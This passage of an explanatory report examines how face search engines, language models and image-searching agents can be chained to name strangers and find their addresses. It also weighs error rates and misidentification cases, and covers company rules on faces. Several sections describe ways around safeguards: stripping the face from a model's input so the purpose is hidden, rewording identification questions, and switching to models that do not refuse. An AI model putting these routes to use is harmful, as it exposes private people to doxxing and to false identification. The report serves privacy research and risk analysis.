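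His claim that PimEyes isn't biometric recognition is also doubtful. The company describes it on its home page as an "advanced face recognition search engine". In 2022, Gobronidze told The New York Times that PimEyes's founders had described a neural network that maps the features of a face and matches it to faces with similar measurements. He also said that PimEyes stores the web addresses of images along with the facial features in them, but no photographs or "individual face templates" (another term for embeddings). But an index that can find a face by its features must hold something that does the same job as a template.

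Gobronidze stood to benefit from the distinction. He told the newspaper that he wasn't worried about privacy regulators because PimEyes worked differently from Clearview AI, whose database several regulators had declared illegal. After the Harvard video, describing his service as less powerful than others also made it look less essential to the project. He may still be right, but his statements are a company's claims about its own product, not measurements.

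No systematic independent audit of PimEyes appears to be public. The best available evidence is an informal test by The New York Times, which searched for a dozen of its journalists with their consent. PimEyes found photographs of all of them, and most of the matches were correct. It found them even when the search picture showed them in sunglasses or a mask, or with their face turned away. One reporter turned up in a crowd at a music festival in 2011, and another in the blurry background of someone else's photograph at a Greek airport.

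This is impressive, but journalists are probably among the easiest people to find, and there were only twelve of them. Even if they had been a random sample of the public, the 95% interval for the share of people PimEyes can find would start at about 76%. The result also isn't directly comparable with I-XRAY's success rate of about a third, because the newspaper only needed to find a photograph, while the students needed a name and were working from video of strangers.

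### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

When The New York Times tested PimEyes on a small group of journalists, the wrong matches for women often came from pornography sites. An error like that could seriously harm someone if an employer or acquaintance believed it. The test included too few people, and the newspaper published no count of the errors, so the results can't establish whether women get more false matches than men on PimEyes or just more damaging ones.

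NIST reported in 2019 that face recognition algorithms had higher false match rates for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young, although results varied a great deal between algorithms. Grother gives figures for one algorithm from 2023, which falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

Those figures come from one-to-one comparisons. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that false positive rates are often more than 100 times higher for the worst-served group, but that the absolute differences between groups are often below one percentage point and many algorithms are 98–99% accurate for everyone. This is reassuring for a phone or a passport gate, which compares each person with a single photograph. A face search engine compares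 each face with its whole gallery, so a small difference in error rates can lead to a large difference in the number of false matches.

Grother gives a hypothetical example of this. A gallery has 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is one in 100,000 within the first group and one in ten million within the second, and there are no false matches between the groups. A thousand searches for people from the first group who are not in the gallery would produce 200 false matches. The same number of searches for people from the second group who are not in the gallery would produce eight, even though the gallery has four times as many people from that group.

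False positive rates can differ widely between demographic groups. In a one-to-many test, NIST set the threshold so that about one in 500 searches for Eastern European women gave a false positive. At that threshold, one of the algorithms gave a false positive in one in 16 searches for East Asian women.

Independent researchers have also begun to test commercial services. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) compared five commercial cloud services and found lower accuracy for Asian women. It tested whether the services could tell if two photographs showed the same person, so it didn't measure searches of a web-scale gallery. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for PimEyes or its rivals. Their accuracy probably varies between groups too, but it isn't known by how much.

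### People the engine cannot find

A face search engine can find someone only if its index contains a photograph of them. Someone who posts every day may still be absent if all their accounts are private, as museeinformatique.fr's *PimEyes gratuit* points out. But a person who has never posted a picture can be in the index because a wedding photographer, an employer or a local newspaper posted one of them. People therefore can't tell from their own posting habits whether a stranger could find them.

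Someone may also be findable on one engine and not another. A person whose only public photographs are on social media could be missing from PimEyes but present on FaceCheck.ID. People can ask either engine to remove them from its results, although removal does not always last.

If a face search engine always returns a fixed number of faces, every search for someone who isn't in its gallery returns only the wrong people, which Grother describes as a false alarm rate of 100%. A similarity threshold can prevent this, but only if the operator sets it high enough for the size of the gallery.

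The user may not notice that a result shows the wrong person. People are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, and recent algorithms are far better at it. Relying on a quick look at the results is risky, particularly since the search engine returns the wrong faces because they resemble the right one. The pages showing those faces may still contain real names.

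## How a language model turns search results into a name and an address

A face search engine produces a list of links, some of them to pages about the wrong person. Turning that list into a name used to take a human reader. 404 Media's *The end of privacy is a Taylor Swift fan TikTok account* describes a TikTok account with 90,000 followers that did it by hand. Whoever ran the account took a screenshot of somebody in a viral video, cropped the face, ran it through face recognition software, and published the person's full name, social media profile and sometimes employer. Bellingcat, an organisation of online investigators, warns in its guide to PimEyes that a match may show somebody else, and advises combining it with other research. I-XRAY used a language model to get a name from the search results.

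### Five pages about one face

In an invented example of this reading, somebody photographs a woman at a bus stop, and a face search returns five pages.

| Page | Picture | Names in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper, 2018 | Four women after a charity run | Dana Prewitt, Ines Corley, Ruth Amsel and Jo Tandy in the caption; Mark Feld, reporter |
| Physiotherapy clinic | A portrait | Ines Halloway, physiotherapist |
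| Architect's portfolio | A new library, with a woman at a café table in the background | Peter Ostrand, architect |
| Running club blog, 2021 | A couple at a party | Ines and Tom Halloway, who met at the 2018 charity run |
| Theatre company abroad | An actress on stage | Klara Winther |

The language model first has to work out why each name is on its page. Mark Feld wrote the article and Peter Ostrand designed the library, so neither is likely to be the person pictured. Dublin Inquirer's *As government moves to give Gardaí facial-recognition tech, it’s already available* describes almost the same situation, in which PimEyes found a person on an architect's website because they happened to be sitting outside a café near the building.

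The clinic page is the best evidence because it has one portrait and one name. The newspaper caption lists four women, none of them called Halloway. But one is Ines Corley, and the running club's post connects an Ines Halloway to the same 2018 run, so Ines Corley probably became Ines Halloway when she married. Klara Winther is probably a lookalike, since she lives in another country and nothing connects her to the other pages. The answer is Ines Halloway, a physiotherapist.

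This reasoning is easy for a person and for a current language model, but it depends on which pages the search finds. Suppose the clinic and the running club had taken their pages down. The newspaper page would still have four women with no way to choose between them, while the theatre page would have one portrait with one name, so a reader in a hurry would pick Klara Winther. A model that received only the text could even pick Peter Ostrand, because its input would not show that the face was a woman's.

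Without the running club's post, the model might treat Corley and Halloway as two people and choose the wrong one. It could also make the opposite mistake and merge two people who share a name.

A page can also put a false name beside the right face. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, ran a face search on two photographs that an undercover officer had received from a dating-app account, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. The search correctly identified the man in the photographs, and the police arrested him. But the account belonged to someone else, who had copied the pictures from the man's Facebook page.

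### What the model receives

A program might send a model the text of the five pages with a request to name the person they have in common. The request contains no photograph and doesn't mention a face or a bus stop. A librarian merging catalogue entries for an author who changed her name might send a very similar request, as might a sales team removing duplicate contacts. Nothing in the model's input shows that the task is to identify a face, because only the program that collected the pages has a record of the face search.

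A programmer could send the pictures too. A vision-language model could then count along the row of runners and easily rule out Peter Ostrand. But the input would then include a stranger's face, and a provider's rules about faces could apply to it. Leaving out the pictures hides the purpose of the task, but it also removes the best way to check the answer.

It isn't clear whether I-XRAY sent its language model the pictures or only the text.

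### Naming people from text alone

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well models read face search results. Two studies from 2026 measured a related ability, naming a person from text about them, but neither started from a face.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarised each user's posts, with names, account handles and other direct identifiers removed. An agent then searched the web for the person who fitted the summary. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and gave a wrong name 25 times. In nearly all the other cases, it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

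Recall is the share of people the system names correctly, here 67%. Precision is the share of the names it gives that are correct, here 90% (226 of 251). A system can usually raise its precision by giving no name when its confidence is low, but this lowers its recall.

A second experiment is closer to the step in which a language model reads search results to identify someone. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Software first turned a summary of each user into a list of numbers, much as a face recognition program does with a face, and picked the 100 accounts most similar to each profile. A language model then chose one of these accounts or none, and a stronger model checked the choice. At 99% precision, the similarity search alone found 4.4% of the accounts, and adding the language models raised this to 45.1%.

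The big improvement in this experiment came from reading a shortlist ranked by similarity, and a face search engine also supplies such a shortlist. This makes it more believable that language models made I-XRAY fully automatic, as its builders claim, although the two shortlists contain different things.

These people had chosen to link their accounts in public, so they were probably easier to find than most, and Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to other people, because a well-calibrated system has no reason to guess wrongly more often about them. This argument is less convincing for face search, where the wrong results are lookalikes. A lookalike with a detailed staff page may seem a better answer than the right person with a vague caption.

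*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether language models could identify real people from AI-written interviews with them. The 822 people had identified themselves in question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. A language model used facts from those pages to write an interview with each person about using AI at work, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Fifteen combinations of model and settings then tried to name each person, most using a tool that allowed up to ten web searches. The best five succeeded on 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews.

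Finding the right page was the hard part. The best combination got a search result containing the person's name for only 53.3% of the interviews. Once the name had appeared in a result, the models identified the person in 91.2% of cases. In an identification chain, a face search engine finds the page, which suggests that the language model is left with the step it does well.

But the 91.2% figure may not apply to the bus stop example. A model in this test had a whole interview to compare with each page, so it could reject a candidate whose career didn't fit. At the bus stop, the model has no description of the woman apart from the pages it finds. If the pages are all about a lookalike, they will still be consistent with each other.

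The models' confidence was a useful sign of whether a name was correct. For the six strongest combinations with search, 89% to 97% of the names marked as high confidence were correct, compared with 18% to 45% of all suggested names. When the right person was in the results but a model settled on another answer, it gave a specific wrong name 81.6% of the time.

Occupation also made a large difference. On average, the models named 51% of professors with high confidence but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's university, field and publications together identify one person, while an actor shares credits with a large cast. A face search could well show a similar pattern, since a staff portrait is easier to interpret than a group photograph.

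Everyone in the test had already put their identity and work online, so the results don't show how many ordinary people a model could name. Wen and Li also searched for the participants in 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published without names. They accepted a match only if it recurred across repeated runs, and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. They used a smaller model for this and had no list of true identities to check against, but the drop from nearly half is still a reason not to assume the higher rate applies to other people.

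In the same experiment, Wen and Li got 42 of the 43 matches when they openly asked for the interviewee's identity, and 27 when their requests never mentioned identification. In a separate test on 143 of the synthetic interviews, an instruction not to identify anyone cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. Of the responses that withheld a name, 37% came after a search had already found it. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking this kind of use because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which people routinely ask models to do.

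### From the name to an address

A user who has a name can look for an address on a people-search site. Context calls the one used in I-XRAY a "public records search engine". People-search sites in the United States generally compile property deeds, court filings and, where state law allows it, voter rolls, and add information they buy from other data brokers. In a country where such records aren't public, a user would probably find less from a name.

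The records are organised by name and address, so a common name brings up several people. If first names and surnames were independent, then

expected people with the name = population × share with the first name × share with the surname

Somebody with an unusual name is much easier to find. Suppose one person in 250 has a certain first name and one in 400 has a certain surname. One person in 100,000 would have both, or about 50 people in a metropolitan area of five million. A photograph gives a rough age, which rules out some of them, but people who share a first name are often close in age because first names go in and out of fashion. If one person in 10,000 had the first name and one in 50,000 had the surname, probably nobody else in the country would have both.

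Officials have better information for telling people apart, such as a date of birth, which a stranger's face doesn't reveal. After a mass shooting in Maine, social media users shared a photograph of a man they wrongly identified as the suspect. The state's Department of Public Safety told the Daily Dot that he was not the suspect and had a different date of birth.

Even the right record may be out of date. For example, Ines Halloway might still be listed under her former surname, Corley, at a flat she left before her wedding.

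### How the errors multiply

Each step can work fairly well while the whole chain often fails. Suppose that the face search finds the right person 80% of the time. When it does, the model picks the right name 90% of the time, and when the name is right, the lookup gives the current address 70% of the time. The chance of getting everything right is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504

In an invented example with 100 strangers, the chain would give about 50 correct addresses. It would fail at the face search for 20 people, at the name for 8 and at the address for about 22. The example doesn't explain I-XRAY's results, since many combinations of failure rates would produce its overall rate of one in three.

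Multiplying the rates works only if each one comes from cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. It also doesn't show how many people would be matched with somebody else's details. If the chain stopped whenever a result was uncertain, most of the 50 failures might simply have no answer, but if it always gave an answer, about half of the addresses would be wrong.

People who have no usable page online add another kind of error. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this problem in their text searches, and the same arithmetic applies to faces:

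precision = (*p* × *T*) / (*p* × *T* + *p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *F*)

Here *p* is the share of people who can be found at all. *T* is the share of findable people who get the right name, *W* is the share of findable people who get a wrong one, and *F* is the share of unfindable people who get any name. With invented values of 60% for *T* and 5% for both *W* and *F*, 92% of the names given are right if everybody can be found, 86% if half can, and 55% if only one person in ten can. The same software could therefore look reliable at a conference of professors, yet get almost half the names it gives wrong at a bus stop if few people there can be found.

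### Wrong names in practice

Few well-documented cases show members of the public using a face search engine and naming the wrong person. One that comes close followed a rally in Los Angeles on 6 January 2021, the day of the attack on the US Capitol. According to VICE's *How normal people deployed facial recognition on Capitol Hill protesters*, a Twitter user ran a photograph of a man through PimEyes, which returned what looked like the same man on a car dealership's staff page. Dozens of users spread his name, and within hours Toyota tweeted that he no longer worked at the dealership.

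VICE could not confirm his identity with certainty, but the dealership's lawyer said he "didn't deny" being in the pictures. So the name was probably right, but it was unclear what he had been doing. The users accused him of attacking a woman, who first said he had helped her to safety, then a day later said he might have hurt her more than he helped. VICE also mentions a firefighter who online searchers said was at the Capitol when he was several states away, though it doesn't attribute that mistake to face search.

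The case of Kimberlee Williams is clearer. Somebody on an email list ran a picture of a bank fraud suspect through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name and photograph, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. A bank investigator passed the name to police in Montgomery County, Maryland, and mentioned the software. The investigator wrote to police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams. Those police had a name but no indication that it came from a face search, much like a language model that receives only text.

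Williams lived in Oklahoma and told police she had never been to Maryland before they flew her there. An officer told her, "It's very obvious it's you." She spent six months in jail before the charges were dropped, according to The Washington Post's *‘That wasn’t me’*. The resemblance that convinced the officer is weak confirmation of any face search result. In another case, the American Civil Liberties Union argued that putting a lookalike found by face search in a photo line-up also taints what the witness says. The group has counted at least 15 people whom police arrested after bad face matches since 2019, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026).

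If AI has altered a picture, the search can start with a face that belongs to nobody. In September 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to sharpen a photograph of a shooting suspect. PolitiFact found that the result showed a different person, and a sheriff's office in Utah shared one of these pictures as a "much clearer image". Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, said in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) that such tools tend to invent facial details, so a sharp picture can still be useless for identifying anyone.

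In January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, and users asked Grok to show him without the mask. The face Grok invented spread with the name Steve Grove, though it is unclear where the name came from. No report establishes that anyone used a face search engine, but *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the picture resembled a real Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Missouri. Another Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, also received angry messages.

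The gun shop owner pointed out that he had never been to Minnesota, did not work for the immigration agency and had 20 inches of hair. Meta removed his personal Facebook account anyway and quickly rejected his appeal.

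## Agents that run image searches themselves

In I-XRAY, Nguyen and Ardayfio's program ran every search in a fixed order and passed the results to a language model. An agent instead decides after each result whether to search again or answer.

A model inside a fixed program may receive only text, as in the bus stop example. An agent usually has the photograph, the question and the search results together, which gives it much better grounds for refusing. But an agent also lets someone without the programming skill to build I-XRAY ask a question about a photograph and leave the agent to decide to run an image search.

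Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs in *MMSearch-R1*. In the fixed version, every question triggered one image search and then one text search. In the agent version, the model could answer at once or run up to two searches. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Across five sets of questions about pictures, a small model got 51.6% right with the fixed order before this training and 54.6% right after it, when it could choose its searches. It also ran about a third fewer searches. The trained model still beat the original when both had to follow the fixed order, so the freedom to choose explains only part of the improvement.

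### An agent's loop, step by step

*TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) describes an agent with eight basic tools, including a crop tool, a reverse image search, a text search and a page reader. The agent can make one tool call per turn and up to fifteen per question. One question in the paper includes a picture of Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and asks what year "he" gave $50 million to create the Hastings Initiative.

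Suppose that the picture shows Hastings on a stage with two other people. An agent with these tools could answer the question in six steps:

1. **Look.** The model finds three people, a podium and no readable caption. It can't tell who "he" is.
2. **Crop.** It cuts out the man at the podium, so that the stage and the other people don't dominate the search.
3. **Search by image.** It submits the crop and gets back pages with similar pictures, several of which have Hastings's name in the title.
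4. **Read.** It opens one of the pages and checks that the caption refers to the man in the picture.
5. **Search by text.** It searches for his name together with the donation.
6. **Answer.** It gives the year and stops.

The model, not a programmer, chose these steps, and another picture could lead to different ones. If the stage had a banner with the speaker's name, the model could read the name there and skip the image search. If a search with the cropped image returned only pictures of podiums, the model could try a tighter crop.

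With its basic tools, the real agent ran a text search before it had established who was in the picture, and wrongly credited the donation to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Sun and colleagues built their system to fix such failures. It collects questions that the agent got wrong, has a language model write new tools for them, and keeps the tools that pass two rounds of checks. With one new tool, which worked out the name of the person in the picture, the agent identified Hastings first and then found the year with a single text search.

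Many of the improvements followed this pattern. The new tools made the agent work out what was in a picture before looking up facts about it, which restored part of the fixed order of steps that an agent is supposed to do without. Another tool, Celebrated Person From Image, helped the agent recognise the winner of Miss Universe Philippines 2021, after the basic agent had guessed at a "Miss Mississippi" pageant. The main set of 264 tools cost $41.44 in fees and took less than three hours to produce.

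The Hastings question asks for a year, but the agent has to identify him to find it, so a safeguard that only looked for questions such as "who is this?" would miss the question.

### What an image search tool returns

The image search tool in MMSearch-R1 returns a thumbnail and page title for up to five web pages. The model has to submit the whole photograph, which Wu and colleagues consider a limitation because the subject may fill only a small part of it. The tool that Sun and colleagues used fetches ten results with titles, links and thumbnails. A second model, the open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B, ranks them and writes a short summary, with instructions to keep names and dates exactly as they appear.

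Both systems get their results from Google's reverse image search rather than a face search engine, so they are poorly suited to naming an ordinary person from a new photograph.

These searches can return a person's name even when the user didn't ask for one. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks which historical event a battle painting shows. The image search returns two pages about the Battle of Flodden, fought in 1513, a discussion of medieval armies, and a stock photo page with "Iván Duque", the name of a former Colombian president, in its title. The model ignores the name and correctly answers that the painting shows Flodden.

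The name was harmless and irrelevant there. A name would matter more if a user submitted a photograph from a company's website and asked who had painted the mural in it. The results might include the original page, with a title naming the employee standing in front of the mural. Neither the user nor the model was looking for her, but the model would now have her name and might mention it. A filter that checked only the user's question would miss this risk because the question is about art.

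A page title is also weak evidence of who is in a picture, like some of the names in the bus stop example. An agent can open the page and check, but it doesn't have to.

Wu and colleagues list several risks of letting models search, including misleading content and copyright problems, and recommend filtering what the tools return. They don't mention the privacy of people in the pictures, although their instructions tell the model to try to recognise faces, among other things.

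### GPT-5's refusals and its test scores

Sun and colleagues ran their agent with several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They report in an appendix that some of the test questions concerned a real person's identity, such as who is in a photograph or which institution a researcher belongs to. GPT-5 declined such questions, even when the answer was a fact about a public figure that was already on many web pages.

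The model that graded the answers counted refusals as errors. The researchers say this is why GPT-5 scored below a Qwen model on some tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the 13 tests, first with no tools and then with the eight basic tools.

| Test | Questions | Qwen3-VL-32B, no tools | Qwen3-VL-32B, tools | GPT-5, no tools | GPT-5, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
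| FVQA | 1,800 | 32.7 | 62.7 | 54.7 | 55.0 |
| InfoSeek | 2,000 | 33.2 | 55.3 | 53.7 | 52.0 |
| MMSearch | 171 | 20.5 | 62.6 | 36.8 | 56.1 |
| SimpleVQA | 300 | 59.0 | 70.3 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| BrowseComp-VL | 399 | 28.8 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 52.4 |

Without tools, GPT-5 beat both Qwen models on all 13 tests. With the basic tools, Qwen3-VL-32B beat it on six, though by less than a point on two of them. Even the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B matched GPT-5 on FVQA and beat it on SimpleVQA, scoring 70.0%.

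Refusals may not explain all of this. On FVQA, Qwen3-VL-32B led by 7.7 percentage points, or about 138 questions. Refusals alone could account for that lead only if GPT-5 declined at least that many questions it could otherwise have answered correctly. Sun and colleagues don't report how many refusals there were or how many questions were about people, so their explanation is plausible but hard to check.

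Tools can also turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. *ReVision* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested another Qwen model on 11,572 questions about pictures, with and without tools for searching the web, opening pages and running code. On 9.7% of the questions, the model was right without tools and wrong with them. Its overall accuracy still rose from 57.8% to 60.1%, which implies that roughly 12% of the answers changed from wrong to right. GPT-5 may have lost some of its correct answers in the same way.

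GPT-5's low scores as an agent are more puzzling because GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored well above them with a fixed sequence of one image search and one text search. Wu and colleagues reported GPT-4o scores of 66.0% on FVQA, 59.1% on InfoSeek and 62.5% on MMSearch with this method. Like GPT-5, GPT-4o had a high refusal rate on identification tasks in *MultiPriv*. One possible explanation for the gap is that the fixed program had already run the image search and given GPT-4o the page titles, so it only had to use the names in them. But the two studies used different tools and instructions, and GPT-5 may have used its tools poorly. Running one model both ways on the same questions about people would help to settle this.

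The appendix is still useful evidence about refusals inside agents. GPT-5 declined some questions even though it had an image search tool that could have helped answer them. This suggests that OpenAI did not train it to avoid naming people from memory but repeat whatever a search tool found.

The study by Sun and colleagues is less informative about strangers. The people in the two published examples are public figures, and the appendix also describes the refused answers as facts about public figures. Sun and colleagues were measuring accuracy rather than safety, so they didn't test whether GPT-5 would answer the same question if it were worded differently. They used an August 2025 version of GPT-5, and later models may refuse more or less often.

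They also don't report when in the loop GPT-5 declined. If it declined before the first image search, nobody learned the name, but if it declined at the end, the search results may already have contained the name, as sometimes happened in Wen and Li's experiment with interviews.

Questions like the one about Hastings leave a similar gap, because GPT-5 may decline to say who a man is but still answer a question about his donation, which requires identifying him. GPT-5 was also the default model for writing the new tools, so it probably wrote the one for recognising celebrities, despite refusing to identify people in its other role.

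A user can also get around a refusal by switching models. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5 and the Qwen models in the same system with the same tools, and they mention refusals only from GPT-5.

The scoring of these tests gives developers little reason to copy GPT-5. A wrong name and a refusal both count as errors, although a wrong name can harm somebody and a refusal can't. The same problem arises in training. Wu and colleagues trained their model with this reward:

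reward = 0.9 × accuracy × search factor + 0.1 × format

Accuracy is 1 if the answer exactly matches the stored one, and 0 otherwise. The search factor lowers the reward for a correct answer that needed a search, and format is 1 if the model laid out its response correctly. A correct answer from memory earns the full reward of 1. A refusal earns at most 0.1, the same as a wrong guess, but a lucky guess earns far more. Training a model this way on questions about people would therefore encourage guessing over declining to answer. This follows from the formula, but the researchers did not measure whether their model became less likely to refuse.

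### Agents connected to smart glasses

*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee et al., 2026) connects an agent to a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The glasses send sound and video to a phone app, which passes about one picture a second to Gemini Live, a Google model for spoken conversation. If the wearer asks for something that requires action, Gemini sends a short description of the task to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the wearer's own computer or a rented server. OpenClaw does the task with tools such as a web browser, email and a calendar, and Gemini tells the wearer the result.

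In their main example, the wearer holds up a product and asks the system to check its price and reviews and, if they look good, add it to an Amazon shopping cart. Gemini recognises the product, OpenClaw finds it on Amazon and adds it to the cart, and the wearer hears a confirmation without having touched a screen.

Four of the researchers used the system in their daily lives in February and March 2026. They made 555 requests, which led to an average of 3.2 tool calls each and a maximum of 27. The median response took 12.2 seconds, compared with ninety seconds for I-XRAY. Most of the requests were for things like shopping, email and looking up facts, so the median isn't an estimate of how long an agent would take to identify somebody.

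In a laboratory test with 12 people, the system completed 85.4% of tasks overall but only 58% of those that involved making a note from a printed receipt, mainly because the camera had trouble with small print.

In some requests, the researchers asked for more information about the person they were about to meet, and the agent checked the calendar and searched the web. While one researcher walked across campus, the agent took a colleague's name from an email and found the colleague's citations, doctoral supervisor, publications and grants. This is close to the lookup step of an identification chain, but the agent got the name from a calendar or an email rather than a face, and Liu and colleagues don't list face search among its skills.

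An agent that can operate a browser can in principle use any website that a person can, so a face search engine wouldn't need to offer it a special connection. The model might refuse, and the website might block the agent or demand payment. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, but they distinguish a bystander's familiar worry about being recorded from the thought that "that person's AI might be identifying and searching me", and call for separate studies of how bystanders feel about it.

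Their design also divides the task between two models. Gemini receives images of what the wearer sees, but it can pass OpenClaw a request that is only a single line of text. If that line contained a name, the second model would have no sign that the name came from a stranger's face. An agent's advantage over a fixed program is that one model sees the whole task, and this advantage is lost when the agent hands part of the work to another.

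Pictures from glasses are also harder to search with than the pictures in most tests. *SUPERGLASSES* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,422 questions about photographs taken with three models of smart glasses. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 26 model set-ups tested, answering 43.0% of the questions correctly. The paper's own agent, SuperLens, scored 44.1% with a much smaller model. The agent first decides whether it needs to search. If so, it finds the relevant object in the picture, splits the question into simpler ones and searches with both the image and the text.

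When SuperLens could search only by image, it scored 42.6% if it cropped the photograph to the relevant object first and 36.6% if it submitted the whole photograph. Searching at the wrong time lowered the score more. The model scored 32.8% with no search and 19.5% when the researchers forced it to search with the whole photograph for every question.

These scores cover 14 subject areas, so they don't indicate how well glasses could identify a passer-by. Current models would probably do better than the older ones tested. But the results suggest that the crop in the Hastings example improves the search, since a stranger on a street may take up a small part of the glasses' image.

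Some glasses can already identify people by their faces without an agent. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions products that support face recognition and generate a virtual contact card. An agent could add a memory of the wearer's past encounters. One researcher who used VisionClaw had imported years of personal records into it and could ask when they had first met someone.

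Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026) point out in *From Seeing to Acting* that a user can retry a question after a wrong answer, whereas a false memory stored by an agent may affect the user and other people long afterwards. If an agent saved the wrong name for a stranger, it could bring up that name, and whatever it had found out about the person who really has it, every time the user met the stranger again.

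### Face search and private people

None of these studies measured how often an agent with a face search engine names private people. The agents that searched by image used general search engines, and many of the published examples involve celebrities, products or historical events. The success rate of about a third that the Harvard students gave for I-XRAY doesn't apply to agents either, because an agent can do things that a fixed program can't.

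It can, for instance, try again. A camera on a pair of glasses takes many pictures of the same person, so an agent could search with a second frame if the first returned nothing. This would help it to find people who have photographs online, but it would also produce more wrong names for people who don't. Suppose that each search for a person outside the gallery has a 10% chance of returning a convincing lookalike. If the searches were independent, the chance of at least one lookalike after five frames would be

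1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

The true figure would probably be lower, since searches with five pictures of one face tend to return the same lookalikes or none. But an agent that keeps searching until it has an answer will sometimes stop at a wrong one, and the mistake may be hard to notice because the agent had already rejected several empty results.

A proper test would need volunteers, as the campus experiment by Acquisti and his colleagues did, and some of them should have few or no photographs online. The researchers would have to count correct names, wrong names, failed searches and refusals separately, and record whether each refusal came before or after the agent had found a name.

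## What an assistant's refusal can stop

In the TOOLSMITH experiments, GPT-5 declined some questions about people even though it had an image search tool. OpenAI chose to train it that way, and other companies have made different choices. How much such refusals protect a stranger depends on what a company's rules cover, how often its models follow them, and whether the person building an identification chain needs that company's model.

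### Written rules on faces and personal data

Companies set limits in several places. A usage policy binds the customer, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. Training shapes how the model responds to all users. A system prompt, a set of instructions the company puts before each conversation, adds rules for one app.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) contain three rules that are relevant to identification. Customers may not compile, monitor, profile or distribute people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. They may not use OpenAI's services for face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. They also may not use the services for real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, which means identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. This version takes effect on 20 November 2026,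 but its changelog mentions no change to the privacy rules, so they probably apply already.

The rule on private information covers personal data, however the customer obtained it. The rule on databases covers the gallery, and the rule on public spaces covers faces and where the identification happens. None mentions search tools or agents. For customers in Europe, OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* also lists building face recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping as a prohibited practice.

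If a chain like I-XRAY used an OpenAI model, it would probably break the rule on private information by attaching a home address to a name. It would less clearly break the rule on public spaces, because PimEyes would do the biometric matching and the OpenAI model would only read web pages. A request for only the name of a stranger in an uploaded portrait is even harder to classify, because the answer may come from a public staff page, and a name there is not obviously private or sensitive.

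OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a separate document, the Model Spec. The October 2025 version tells models to follow instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer, partial answer (OpenAI, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the AI commentator Zvi, lists the categories in an earlier version. That version restricted sensitive personal data but let a model transform such material, for example by translating or summarising it, if the user supplied it. This exception matters when a program supplies the text of five web pages and asks which name they share, because that task is close to summarising, though it goes further.

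In August 2024, Anthropic's system prompt for its assistant, Claude, included a rule that was only about faces. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) quoted its instruction to respond "as if it is completely face blind". Claude was not to name anybody in an image or imply that it recognised them. If the user supplied a name, Claude could discuss that person without confirming that the picture showed them. This rule is simple and easy to test, but it has no effect when a program sends the model only text.

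Anthropic's newer *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains a more flexible rule about drawings of copyrighted characters. Claude is supposed to judge a request by what the finished picture would show, even if the user never names the character, and to keep declining narrower or reworded versions later in the conversation. Under a similar rule for people, an assistant would judge an answer by whether it amounts to a stranger's name and address, whatever the question was.

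The rules in these prompts cover Anthropic's web and mobile apps. Anthropic's *System Prompts* says they do not apply to the Claude API, which other companies' programs use to call the model. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork. So when a program sends Claude text from a face search, the only limits are the behaviour trained into the model, Anthropic's terms for customers and any checks it runs on API traffic.

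Companies have also changed which uses they refuse. In July 2023, OpenAI held back face recognition in ChatGPT because some places require consent to use biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, once barred every customer from using them to identify people from pictures of their faces. Its May 2024 terms depended more on who was using the camera and where. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reported that the terms completely banned US police from using the models for face recognition and banned police elsewhere from running real-time face recognition on body cameras in uncontrolled surroundings.

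### How often models refuse

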